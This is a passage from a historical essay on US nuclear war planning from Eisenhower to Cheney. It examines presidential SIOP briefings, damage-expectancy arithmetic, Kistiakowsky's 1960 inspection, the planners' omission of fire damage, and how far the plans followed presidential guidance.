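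On 11 May, more than three months after his briefing, Nixon took part in an exercise while flying back from Florida on the airborne command post, a converted Boeing 707 from which a president could direct a war. The exercise probably involved running through the SIOP options. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, called it "pretty scary" in his diary. Nixon wanted to know a great deal, above all how many people the attacks would kill, and Haldeman thought the casual talk of millions of deaths worried Nixon.

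Kissinger studied the plan much harder, and he sometimes struggled too. In 1969 Laird forwarded him a report in which the Joint Chiefs argued that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" across the top for his military assistant.

### Carter, Reagan and their successors

Carter prepared more thoroughly than most presidents. He had trained in reactor technology as a naval officer, and in office he ran exercises to rehearse what would happen if the country detected an attack. On 6 October 1977 he took part in a war game that simulated incoming Soviet missiles. Kos and Gibbons call him the first president to join a nuclear war game, though that depends on whether Nixon's airborne exercise counts as one.

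The game apparently led Carter to cut the number of people on the secure telephone call during an attack. He also asked for the options in the decision handbook on a single sheet of paper, because he realized he would need something simple and quick. Much of the record is still secret, including whether he retaliated in the game and, if so, whether he waited for the Soviet missiles to land. Still, the game served as an audit of the procedure, since he found a fault and tried to get it fixed. But the fault was in how the government presented the plan to him, and playing the game would not have shown him whether the options themselves were well designed.

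At their first meeting after the 1980 election, Carter urged Reagan to learn all he could about the plans before his inauguration. Reagan was briefed on the SIOP and the White House's emergency arrangements before taking office. In February 1982 military leaders briefed him on the SIOP again ahead of Ivy League 82, an exercise that included a nuclear exchange. They told him that a Soviet surprise attack could kill 80 million Americans and would probably target the president's emergency locations. His reaction is unrecorded, but Kos and Gibbons quote his 1983 diary, where he wrote that a SIOP briefing had described events "that could lead to the end of civilization".

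As vice president, George H. W. Bush evidently knew how to give a launch order but not how large an attack it could start. He had been briefed on how the military authenticates the order near the start of his eight years in that office. Yet he was stunned when he was briefed as president. "I had no idea we had so many weapons," he said, and asked what the country needed them for.

Public accounts of briefings since 1993 mostly describe how the presidents felt. Thomas McLarty, Bill Clinton's chief of staff, remembered catching Clinton's eye during the briefing and sensing that both were thinking about the weight of the responsibility. Barack Obama told an adviser in 2008 that a nuclear briefing was perhaps one of the most sobering experiences of his life. Joe Biden, who had decades of experience with nuclear policy before he became president, had argued that the weapons' sole purpose should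 be to deter nuclear attacks, but his administration's 2022 review left the existing policy largely in place. None of this reveals what the briefers said, so it cannot show whether the briefings have improved since 1969.

### A summary of a summary

The decision handbook is two steps removed from the plan because the attack options summarize thousands of separate weapon assignments, and the handbook condenses those options into an outline of targets, delivery systems and timing. Carter wanted the outline on one page. The president also has a laminated card, which contains codes that prove his identity but no information about the plan. Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

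A handbook like this can show a president which attacks he may order, roughly how large they are, what he may leave out and how many people they are estimated to kill. It has no room to explain how the planners made that estimate or why they prepared these options rather than others. For example, a page can list a withhold for China without explaining how leaving China out would affect the rest of the attack. Adding such explanations would make the book slower to use, and Carter already found it too slow.

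Advisers can fill some of the gaps. Under current procedures, military lawyers help develop the options beforehand, and a president facing an incoming attack would hold an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others. But the president could get a useful answer about an option's weak points only if someone on the call had studied them before the crisis.

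### Horror and understanding

Kos and Gibbons examined every administration from Truman's to Biden's and concluded that presidents were horrified by plans for total nuclear war. They rely on diaries, memoirs and the memories of aides, and some of their best examples are not reactions to the American plan. Eisenhower was "visibly shaken" in 1956 by a briefing on what a war would do to the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*, Kennedy's remark "And we call ourselves the human race" may have followed a briefing by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that estimated the results of a nuclear war. The study by Kos and Gibbons also contains minor errors, such as dating the Cuban missile crisis to 1963. Its general finding is still believable, because presidents of both parties reacted in much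 the same way for half a century.

Their horror shows that they had grasped the scale of the killing, which is the most important fact about the plan. But a president who hears that 80 million people could die will be horrified whether or not the number is right, and he will not have learned which of his choices could reduce it. His horror also does not guarantee that the policy will change. Reagan thought that people in the Pentagon who considered a nuclear war "winnable" were "crazy". Yet guidance from the early 1980s, in force until Clinton replaced it in 1997, required the military to be ready to win a long one. Reagan may have accepted this as a way to deter the Soviet Union, so it does not prove that he misunderstood his own policy, but it does show that a president's feelings about nuclear war are a poor guide to the orders in force.

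The questions asked about the plans are better evidence of whether leaders could audit them. Bush asked what all the weapons were for, which is what an auditor should ask, and a review under his defense secretary found that the country had far more than its targets required. The eight questions from 1961 went further, because they were about things the briefing had left unclear and a president would need to know to choose sensibly.

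It seems that a president doesn't personally need to study the target list. He needs to know what he can order and what would follow, and the aim point for a particular airfield helps with neither. The 1961 briefing fell short even by this standard, because it gave Kennedy very few choices about what to attack and no usable estimate of the deaths. The 1969 briefing did better on the choices.

The consequences that a president hears about are the planners' own estimates, so he relies on other people to have checked them. The National Security Archive concludes that civilians did not scrutinize the target planning staff in this way in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, partly because the staff was isolated in Nebraska. Kennedy's briefing ended by assuring him that the plan should let the United States prevail. A decade later, a report for a committee that Kissinger chaired found that American forces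 could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could not significantly limit the damage to the United States. The Soviet arsenal had grown enormously by then, so the assurance may have been true when Kennedy heard it. Nixon could care whether an attack would protect the country without seeing the target list, but he needed someone who had worked through the planners' figures to tell him that it would not.

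## Checking the damage calculations

The central calculation in the nuclear war plan is short enough to do by hand. It works out how many weapons are needed to reach a required damage expectancy, which is the probability that a target suffers enough damage.

### From a percentage to a number of weapons

Suppose each of n weapons succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The damage expectancy is the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

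In late October 1960 the Joint Chiefs' liaison officer in Omaha reported that the bombers and missiles in the draft plan had a 74.5 percent chance of reaching their targets, according to Burr. Assume for simplicity that any weapon that arrives is certain to destroy its target. Then p is 0.745, and the formula gives these results:

| Weapons assigned | Damage expectancy | Gain from the last weapon | Average number arriving |
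|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | | 0.7 |
| 2 | 93.5% | 19.0 points | 1.5 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 4.8 points | 2.2 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 1.2 points | 3.0 |

The second weapon makes a big difference and the fourth makes very little. Burke made the same point to the Navy's admirals in December 1960 in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, warning that at high levels of assurance "the flat part of the curve is reached".

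To find the number of weapons for a required damage expectancy D, a planner rearranges the formula to get n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. This makes it possible to check a claim that Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, made to Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, during McNamara's visit to Omaha in February 1961. York said that lowering the requirement from 90 percent to 70 would halve the force needed, and that raising it to 99 would double it.

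York was right. Going from 90 percent to 70 multiplies the number of weapons by ln(0.3)/ln(0.1), or about 0.52. Going from 90 to 99 multiplies it by ln(0.01)/ln(0.1), which is exactly 2. The value of p cancels out, so McNamara could have checked the claim without knowing how reliable any bomber or missile was. Planners have to round up to whole weapons, but the result still holds when p is 74.5 percent, where requirements of 70, 90 and 99 percent take one, two and four weapons. A secretary of defense could therefore halve or double the number of weapons the military said it needed by changing the required percentage, without reviewing any targets.

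The formula depends on weapons failing independently, but two bombs on the same aircraft can be lost together if a fighter shoots it down. George Rathjens, who inspected the plan for the White House, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986) that the planners allowed for this. They might aim a submarine's missile, a land-based missile and a bomber at the same place, so that losing one would not spare the target.

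Averages are also less reliable in a small attack. Walker (1983), who worked as a scientist on the target planning staff, explains in *Strategic Target Planning* that the SIOP uses average values throughout, and that lucky and unlucky cases tend to cancel out in a large attack. If 1,000 targets each have a damage expectancy of 90 percent and the outcomes are independent, an attack would destroy about 900 of them and almost certainly at least 870. With ten such targets, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35 percent.

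Walker's example was the atomic bombing of Japan. The Hiroshima mission went almost exactly to plan. On the second mission, the crew made three runs over their primary target, Kokura, without seeing it. They then flew to Nagasaki and dropped the bomb through a hole in the clouds, missing the aim point by several thousand feet or by more than a mile and a half, depending on which record is correct. A president who ordered a small attack would be much more likely to get a result very different from the one in his briefing book.

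### What SIOP-62 required

The Joint Chiefs set the percentages in their targeting orders for SIOP-62. Censors blacked out these percentages, but Burr thinks a draft called for a 90 percent chance of severely damaging nuclear forces and a 90 percent chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in urban targets. The orders also set the 75 percent minimum for weapons reaching their release points.

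A planner could combine these numbers in more than one way. If the 90 percent standard applied only after the weapons arrived, a target could meet both standards with an overall chance of 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 percent. If it applied to the attack as a whole, the weapons had to arrive at least 90 percent of the time.

The planners went well above the minimum. Assurance of delivery averaged 85 percent, according to the National Security Archive. In November 1960 Burke complained about a 97 percent requirement for 202 aim points. The planners later reduced the number of aim points with that requirement to seven, but set a 95 percent requirement for another 215. Rathjens had a "vague recollection" that the Pentagon had asked for 90 percent destruction and that the planners in Omaha treated this as a minimum and aimed for 97. By the formula, going from 90 to 97 percent takes about 50 percent more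 weapons.

Under SIOP-62, a first strike with the whole force would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 aim points, about three for each. In retaliation, the alert force, the part ready to leave at short notice, would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points. Fred Kaplan, who read the Navy's files at the same time as Rosenberg, put the full attack's explosive power at 7,847 megatons. One megaton equals a million tons of TNT, or nearly 70 Hiroshima bombs. He reported an official estimate of 285 million dead.

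The planners may have had good reason to assign an average of three weapons to each aim point. A single weapon with a 74.5 percent chance of destroying its target would leave about one target in four standing. A Soviet attack might also destroy many of the American bombers on the ground. If half the force were lost, each weapon's chance would fall to about 37 percent, and four weapons per target would give a damage expectancy of only 84 percent. Rathjens, a critic of the plan, conceded that with so much redundancy the United States would have done "pretty well" after losing part of its force.

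But the target list was the same for a first strike and for retaliation. In a first strike there would be no such losses to make up for, and in retaliation some weapons would hit airfields that Soviet bombers had already left.

### Kistiakowsky in Omaha

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's civilian science adviser and a chemist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, examined these assignments before the plan took effect. Rathjens, who worked for him, understood that the Navy had prompted his visit because it feared the Air Force would use the plan to justify buying more bombers and missiles. General Power would not have cooperated without a letter from Eisenhower, which gave Kistiakowsky "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense", in Peter Feaver's words.

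Rathjens went first and spent a couple of days looking at the work. He then went with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA, and the planning staff briefed them from 3 to 5 November 1960. Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff was following its orders and making good use of intelligence. The plan mostly combined and expanded SAC's earlier war plans.

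Kistiakowsky was less impressed with the mathematics. The briefers had stressed the objectivity of their procedure, in which they gave each target points for its military worth and computers worked from the points. He found "so many consecutive steps involving judgment" that he thought the points and the computing mattered very little. The planners had worked out two very important aspects of the plan by computer and then redone them by judgment. Censors have removed the passage that would identify the two aspects. He also called the logic the staff used to match weapons to targets "not wholly clear".

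This is a striking admission from a distinguished scientist who carried the president's letter and could question the planners in person. He had only a few days, and might have followed the logic with more time, but no president or secretary of defense was likely to spend even a few days on it.

Kistiakowsky thought these faults mattered little as long as the plan used the entire alert force, because so many weapons would do enormous damage however the staff assigned them. He was more worried about later plans for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack. If the planners assigned those weapons inefficiently, the attack would look weaker than necessary, and the calculations would become "evidence" that the country had too few weapons.

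With some time left at the end of one of his trips, Rathjens asked for an atlas and picked out the Soviet city that he thought most resembled Hiroshima. The plan assigned four weapons to it: one of about four and a half megatons, some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three backups of more than a megaton each. In an interview 26 years later, which WGBH has published as a transcript, he said he was taken aback. Elsewhere in the interview he gave the largest weapon as four megatons, so the exact figures are uncertain. The method was still excellent, because he could see that something was wrong without any mathematics, by comparing the target with a city whose destruction people had studied.

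Kistiakowsky nevertheless advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect. He called it the best anyone could expect under the circumstances, and recommended an immediate review of the orders and procedures to improve the next edition.

The State Department's *Record of Meeting Between Burke and Aurand* is the fullest account of the president's reaction. It is a transcript of a conversation between Admiral Burke and Captain Aurand, Eisenhower's naval aide. Eisenhower had told Aurand he was hearing things "about this Omaha deal that really frighten the devil out of me". He also exclaimed at the number of targets, which someone had told him was 483. The draft plan at the end of October had 654 aim points for the alert force alone.

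To reduce the overkill, Eisenhower also suggested giving each of the other forces "one whack—not ten whacks", using satellites and other reconnaissance to see what was still standing, and having the Navy's Polaris missile submarines destroy what was left. If each shot has a 74.5 percent chance of destroying its target and reconnaissance is perfect, firing one weapon at a time until the target is destroyed takes an average of 1.34 weapons, compared with the four that must be fired at once to reach a 99 percent chance. But this approach required satellites and communications that would keep working in a nuclear war, and in 1960 the first satellite photographs were only just coming in.

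Burke and Aurand were naval officers, so a president who favored Polaris was very welcome news to them. Rathjens had no such stake, but he also remembered Eisenhower as visibly upset. He expected SAC to have a new commander within a week. "But nothing happened," he said. He attributed this partly to Eisenhower's temperament and noted that Eisenhower's presidency was nearly over. Aurand suspected that Kistiakowsky's advice not to reject the plan was "a cover for Kisty".

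It was also unclear whom Eisenhower should have blamed. Kistiakowsky told Aurand that 80 percent of the overkill came from the Joint Chiefs' order to give Soviet nuclear forces the highest priority and damage them heavily. Burke replied that Defense Secretary Gates had told the Chiefs he would sign that order himself if they didn't. Rathjens blamed both the Pentagon, for asking too much, and the planners in Omaha, for adding to it. Eisenhower could have changed the orders regardless of what he thought of Power.

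Instead, he sent Kistiakowsky's report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs and the planning staff on 20 January 1961, his last day in office. The Air Force's first reply, in March, disputed a statistical comparison in the report but avoided its main criticisms. SIOP-62 took effect two weeks later. The inspection had found real faults, but it came when the plan was almost finished and the administration almost over, and Kistiakowsky himself advised against delaying the plan.

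### Computers and judgment

A week before Kistiakowsky arrived, Rear Admiral Paul Blackburn of Burke's staff had reported the Navy's finding that SAC's computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting work and people did the rest by hand. The planners entered fixed values into the machines, including an average explosive power of 3.8 megatons per weapon. They also assumed that every weapon would explode at ground level, which produces the most fallout.

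Kistiakowsky wrote that the staff made extensive use of computers, which seems to contradict the Navy. Both may be right, because a staff can run many calculations and then use its own judgment to override the results.

The planners still worked largely by hand more than twenty years later. Walker wrote in 1983 that they used the computer mainly to manage information, while an analyst decided which weapon to match with each target. He strongly defended this practice, arguing that the plan involved many unusual decisions that called for military judgment and that analysts needed chances to check the half-finished plan for mistakes.

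This is sensible as quality control, but it makes an outside check harder. An auditor can check a calculation by rerunning it, but checking a judgment requires the officer's reasons, which a list of weapons and aim points does not contain.

### McNamara's questions

McNamara went to Omaha on 4 February 1961, two weeks after taking office. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the Navy's senior officer on the planning staff, called McNamara's questions about probability "penetrating" but thought his understanding of the effects of nuclear weapons was weak.

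McNamara asked how many weapons the planners' criteria would assign to a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each. (A kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT.) Their total of 240 kilotons was about eleven times the yield of the 22-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. York suggested a different answer, weapons totaling one megaton, or 1,000 kilotons.

The plan assigned weapons totaling more than seven megatons to the city Rathjens found in his atlas. He may have misremembered, or overlooked military targets nearby. Or the planners may have answered a hypothetical question about the smallest attack that met their criteria, while the real plan used SAC's much larger weapons. McNamara could have settled the matter by asking which weapons were assigned to a few actual cities, as Rathjens did.

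He did notice that if the planners assigned four weapons to make sure that one arrived, several would usually arrive, and he thought the fallout could be "fantastic". If each weapon had a 74.5 percent chance of arriving, an average of about three of the four would get through.

The planners estimated fallout as if only one weapon would explode at each aim point, and they ignored all Soviet explosions, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). Their damage calculations included extra weapons because some would fail, but their fallout estimates did not count the extra weapons that would explode. Even with the single-weapon assumption, they had trouble keeping within the Joint Chiefs' radiation limits. The 1964 history states that SIOP-62 stayed within the limits because the planners set many weapons to explode in the air, but an earlier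 official history states that the plan exceeded them.

### The other services' objections

Senior officers outside the Air Force had been making similar complaints for months. Burke objected that the damage criteria counted blast but not heat or radiation. The planners also treated a weapon that missed its aim point as doing no damage, though Burke wrote that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

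Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, compared the plan with Hiroshima, as Rathjens had, and said it "revealed the extremes to which we have gone". He too wanted the planners to count fire and radiation, and he feared that fallout from some 3,400 weapons would endanger American forces and allies. General George Decker, the Army chief of staff, thought the damage criteria excessive. He complained that the planners had started from the weapons available and found uses for them, instead of starting from what the attack needed to achieve. General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, objected to attacking China in a war it had not joined.

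Burke had other doubts about the mathematics. The planners used one type of point for military targets and another for cities and industry. When they found that the two could not be added together, they invented a third, which Burke thought had "no real mathematical validity". Missiles were so new that there was little data on their reliability, so the planners assigned many of them to each target and backed up each one with an aircraft. Burke accepted this as reasonable for the time being.

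Some evidence supported the planners. The Defense Atomic Support Agency concluded in a study that the alert force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the required damage to industry. But it considered the effect of a single weapon on each facility, although the SIOP often assigned several.

The critics also had their own interests. A smaller attack would have needed fewer bombers and left more of the budget for submarines and soldiers. They did not always have good information, either. The U.S. Navy's internal paper *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (November 1960) states that it is based on fragmentary documents. But Kistiakowsky, who had seen more of the plan and did not work for any of the services, made much the same criticisms.

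Burke went along with the plan in December. He recorded that the meeting in Omaha had approved it based on Power's presentation, before the target list was available to read. He thought the approval was justified because naval officers had worked on the plan, but he wanted a group in Washington to test it in a war game under the Joint Chiefs. If the planning staff ran the game, he wrote, it would seem like "their inspecting themselves".

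The Navy ran its own game and sent the results to Omaha in August 1961. Power dismissed its conclusions because he considered its assumptions unrealistic. He also complained that civilian organizations had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to get other commands to stop any games that included SAC's forces. In November the Chiefs instead barred civilian contractors from games of current plans, but said commanders could still evaluate the parts that directly concerned them.

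Power was probably sincere about security, since a war game of the real plan would expose its weak points. But as a result, the people who had written the plan and those who would carry it out did most of the testing.

Power told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance on damage criteria was good enough for the next edition, and repeated this in June and July. The Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives in Omaha protested that the methods had hardly changed and that the planners were still giving the enemy every advantage. Such pessimistic assumptions increase the number of weapons required. A planner who assumes that each weapon has a 50 percent chance of success, instead of 74.5 percent, needs four weapons rather than two to reach 90 percent.

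The objections helped to get the president more options in the Joint Chiefs' new guidance of October 1961, but did little to reduce the number of weapons in each. The guidance still called for a 90 percent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, and the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. General Lee Butler went through the plan target by target, but only at the end of the Cold War.

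### Why the planners did not count fire

In 1961 the Army, the Navy, and the Atlantic and Pacific commands also asked the planners to include fire damage, but American war planners were still leaving it out decades later.

Leaving out fire damage is a serious omission for a large weapon over a city. Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, described the effects of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon. The blast would wreck the building and knock down others nearby. Then a "hurricane of fire" would destroy almost everything within 40 to 65 square miles, according to the National Security Archive. That area is equal to a circle about four miles in radius.

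Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) traces the omission of fire to habits that the Air Force formed in the Second World War. American air planners set out to destroy particular factories and installations, and they became experts in blast by working out how much explosive that took. After the war, people with the same outlook studied the nuclear tests and built their handbooks and methods of calculation around blast. Nobody put comparable effort into predicting fire, so planners had no trusted method for it, which made fire look impossible to predict. On this account, fire was left out because the organization kept refining its answer to the question it had started with, and nobody had to conceal anything.

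The planners replied that fire was too unpredictable. How far it spreads depends on the weather, how much there is to burn, and what the blast has knocked down. They had to assure a commander that a target would be out of action, and they could not promise that it would burn. The atomic bombings of Japan give their argument some support, because a firestorm consumed Hiroshima but hilly Nagasaki had no comparable one.

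Ignoring fire is a defensible, cautious assumption for planners who want to be sure of destroying a target such as a factory, since any fire would only add to the damage. But it makes estimates of deaths badly misleading, because it leaves out one of the main causes. Burr warns that the staff's casualty estimates were too low for this reason. A president who heard those estimates would not have known that an assumption meant to ensure targets were destroyed had also lowered the estimated number of deaths.

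Uncertainty alone also cannot explain the decision to leave out fire damage. The planners estimated the reliability of missiles that the services had barely tested, and the chance that a bomber would get through Soviet defenses that nobody had faced. They could have given a low and a high estimate for fire. Researchers had also studied the subject. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists a 190-page report from January 1964 on the fire effects of nuclear weapons, which the government declassified in 2003.

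Leaving out fire could considerably raise the number of weapons needed. Suppose a weapon has a 74.5 percent chance of arriving, and its blast then has a 70 percent chance of doing the required damage. Its overall chance of success is about 52 percent, and by the formula it would take four weapons to reach 90 percent. If fire made the damage practically certain, two would be enough. These figures are illustrative, and fire would matter much less for a buried missile silo than for a factory in a city.

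The omission led to larger requirements, which SAC may have wanted. Admiral Roy Johnson, the planning staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, said in 1980 that SAC's people never seemed satisfied "that to kill once was enough", because overkill created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Eden's explanation and Johnson's are compatible. Habit explains how the omission began, and the prospect of a larger budget gave SAC little reason to correct it when four commands pointed it out.

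### Rebuilding the plan from outside

In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reconstructed the plan without access to it. Its report, *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan: A Time for Change*, found that even the most precise attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill civilians across a wide area, because so many of the weapons would explode at ground level and produce fallout.

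Outsiders can estimate the damage themselves because the physics of blast and fallout is largely public, and so are the locations of cities. They can also show their assumptions and let others change them. But they cannot find out whether the military's own calculations contain a mistake, because they do not know which weapon the planners assigned to which target or what value of p the planners used. If the outside estimate of deaths were several times the official one, a president would have good reason to ask why, but he would still need someone like Kistiakowsky to go to Omaha and find out.

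## Checking whether the plan followed the president's orders

Someone with Kistiakowsky's access could also have compared the plan with the president's orders, but for most of the Cold War no official was responsible for following up presidential guidance, and the planners in Omaha worked as they saw fit (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Presidents and defense secretaries had ordered options for small attacks and for attacks that spared cities. In the mid-1980s a few Pentagon civilians obtained the targeting data and discovered that the plan contained neither.

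### Kissinger's request for smaller attacks

Kissinger wanted the president to be able to use a few nuclear weapons as a signal. If a confrontation with the Soviet Union turned violent, a small attack would show Soviet leaders how close all-out war was while leaving them a reason to stop. He asked the Pentagon to study the idea soon after Nixon's first SIOP briefing in January 1969.

According to Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*, the Joint Chiefs thought limited strikes were dangerous. Like Kennedy's briefer in 1961, they argued that using only part of the SIOP would weaken the rest. If the United States struck a few missile bases, the Soviets might launch their other vulnerable forces before a second American attack could reach them, and destroy American weapons that the SIOP needed. Even if the Soviets held back, they would go on higher alert. The Chiefs also feared that if Soviet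 leaders learned Washington was considering small attacks, they would take the threat of a large one less seriously.

Civilians had doubts too. Ivan Selin, a Pentagon analyst, did not expect the Soviets to attack selectively. R. Jack Smith of the CIA told Kissinger that once nuclear weapons started landing, "the response is likely to be irrational". Kissinger wondered how anyone could rationally order a total attack instead. Both men were probably right, because a small attack could easily have led to total war, and a president who could threaten only a total attack might not be believed.

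In July 1969 Kissinger requested a study of how well American forces could handle something less than all-out war. According to *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005), the study concluded that the country could carry out a prepared attack well, but that its command centers were too vulnerable and not capable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

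Little changed until early 1972, when Laird appointed a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, to review the targeting policy. Nixon had been complaining in his annual reports to Congress that he lacked alternatives to mass destruction. The Pentagon also had its own reason to review the policy, because a treaty was about to restrict Soviet missile defenses and thousands of American warheads intended to overwhelm those defenses would need new targets.

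By the middle of the year the Foster panel had sorted attacks into major, selective and limited options. The major options were essentially the existing SIOP. The limited options would use small numbers of weapons to gain a local advantage or to signal the risk of a wider war. If limited attacks failed and a general war followed, the large attacks would concentrate on whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover from the war.

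In January 1973, Kissinger's aide Philip Odeen told him that this was a chance to set policy on an issue that had been "out of the President's control" for too long. He also warned that the panel had worked out few details of the limited options. An interagency review endorsed the panel's approach that summer but conceded that there was "no guarantee that escalation can be controlled".

SAC had been studying smaller attacks on its own initiative. In April 1973 its commander, General John Meyer, told a visitor from the government's arms control agency that designing them properly would require a presidential directive and take some time. He doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than "a few missiles" as limited, especially in a crisis.

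### The directive of 1974 and the plan of 1976

Nixon signed the directive on 17 January 1974. It was the first time a president had tried to impose specific guidelines on nuclear war planning, according to Burr. In April, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger followed it with detailed guidance for the military.

Schlesinger set numerical goals for the major attacks. These attacks had to do moderate damage to facilities that made up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese war-supporting economy, and the required damage expectancy could be 90 percent or more. He described the limited options only in general terms. An official with the finished plan could have checked the major attacks against these percentages, but would have had very little to check the limited options against.

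The same year, the Joint Chiefs showed Kissinger a limited option for responding to a Soviet invasion of Iran. It would have fired 200 nuclear weapons at military targets in the southern Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's review of Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear war planning, *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility*, reports that Kissinger screamed, "Are you out of your minds?" The quotation may have been embellished, but 200 weapons was far more than the few missiles Meyer thought the Soviets might accept as limited.

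Some Pentagon planners doubted that limited attacks made sense, or that civilians should be involved in targeting at all, and they deliberately delayed the work. In mid-1975 Kissinger complained to a group of arms control experts that "the SIOP is still the same" and that the planners in Omaha had gained only "some theoretical planning capability".

SIOP-5 took effect in early 1976. According to Burr's 2020 history, it contained no limited strikes. In an earlier article, he described it as consisting mainly of large options, which were useless for signaling. By either account, Kissinger still did not have what he had asked for seven years earlier.

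Civilians accounted for most of the delay, taking five of the seven years to get from Kissinger's request to Nixon's signature. Those years included studies, a panel, another review, a war in the Middle East and Watergate. The military then took two years to produce the plan. General Weinel, the director of the Joint Staff, had predicted at a meeting in August 1973 that it would take up to two years. Kissinger told the Chiefs at the same meeting to start planning as though Nixon had already signed, so they could have begun sooner. The military's more serious failure, though, was the content of the plan.

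### Carter's directive

Zbigniew Brzezinski, who became Jimmy Carter's national security adviser in 1977, found that the military had prepared few limited options. Retaliatory attacks would "remain massive in both direct and collateral damage". Carter ordered a series of studies, and in July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, or PD-59.

In it, he directed the military to be able to fight a nuclear war well enough that the Soviets would not achieve their aims. The first response to a Soviet nuclear attack was to target mainly military forces and the people and systems that controlled them. Planners had to prepare smaller options within the large ones, keep their most survivable weapons in reserve, limit damage to cities, and make it possible to withhold attacks on some targets.

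William Odom, Brzezinski's military adviser, did not think planners could ever anticipate a real war with prepared options. He wanted a staff that could design attacks as the war developed, look at the results and then design the next ones. Carter's directive was a compromise that kept the prepared options but also called for the ability to plan new attacks at short notice.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown issued more detailed guidance a few months later. The commanders followed it "loosely at best", as Burr puts it. The options meant to spare cities would have destroyed them, and all the attacks were still large. Neither Carter nor Brown knew this while in office.

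The planners do seem to have obeyed Carter on China. Censors have removed a sentence from PD-59 that probably concerned taking China out of the SIOP, and the planners did remove China in the early 1980s. It is easy to check whether a plan includes a country, but harder to check whether an attack is limited or spares a city, because that depends on definitions the planners wrote.

### How Miller's team got access

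Franklin Miller, a civilian who directed strategic policy in the secretary of defense's office, had noticed by about 1982 that the war plans did not match the guidance, but it took him several more years to get into a position to act on it. Kaplan's book *The Bomb* (2020) gives the fullest account, and Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!* reproduces long extracts from it.

A source named Ohlert told Miller that the directives he had been reading were fiction, because the officers who wrote the war plan ignored them. The planners had thoroughly worked out and rehearsed only one option, the largest.

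The city withhold was especially misleading because a president who chose it would have believed he was sparing cities that were still targets. Since 1962, every defense secretary had ordered an option that would let the president avoid attacking Soviet or Chinese cities. The planners provided one, but it spared only 24 "urban areas", all regional political centers, and left many other large cities on the target list. The planners defined each urban area as a circle containing 95 percent of the city's population, and they could still strike factories, bases and government buildings outside it.

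An official comparing the guidance with a list of options would have missed this, because the list did include an option to withhold strikes on cities. To catch it, he would have needed the definition of an urban area and the coordinates of the targets.

Miller also asked an intelligence analyst how many incoming missiles Soviet warning systems could tell apart, and was told 200. Beyond that, the missiles merged into a blob on the screen. The smallest "limited" option in the SIOP would have launched nearly 1,000. Every limited option also used bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, because the commanders of each force had insisted on taking part. The missiles would have arrived in about half an hour and the bombers hours later, so the Soviets would have seen a long attack from every direction.

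With the support of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, Miller's group wrote guidance for an option that would actually leave out cities and for a new set of small attacks. They also changed guidance that had sent American pilots in Europe to attack targets assigned to other commands, which had put the pilots at risk.

This was progress, but the group still had not reviewed the whole plan. In 1989, Dick Cheney, the new secretary of defense, asked Miller to sit in on his first SIOP briefing. Miller noticed that the SAC general giving the briefing said nothing about limited options. Both men were struck that the plan used 725 nuclear weapons against the Soviet transportation network. When Cheney asked why, the general shrugged and promised to find out, but according to *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (2022), an article by Kaplan, he never did. Cheney sent Miller to Omaha to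 review the plan and told SAC's officers that Miller had authority to look at everything.

Miller's team also needed the Blue Book, a thick manual containing the planners' formulas and their rules for deciding how many weapons each kind of target required. Cheney's order entitled them to it, but they got it from a lieutenant colonel whom the planning staff had assigned to Miller's office for two years, partly, people suspected, to keep an eye on Miller.

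### What the team found

Miller and his colleague Gil Klinger went through the plan target by target. They asked which targets the guidance required the United States to destroy, and how many weapons that would take.

They traced the 725 weapons to the planners' decision to attack every railroad yard above a certain capacity and every railroad bridge above a certain length. Intelligence specialists told Klinger that this rule had nothing to do with military value, and that the Soviet military did not use some of the yards and bridges. The planners had not targeted road bridges.

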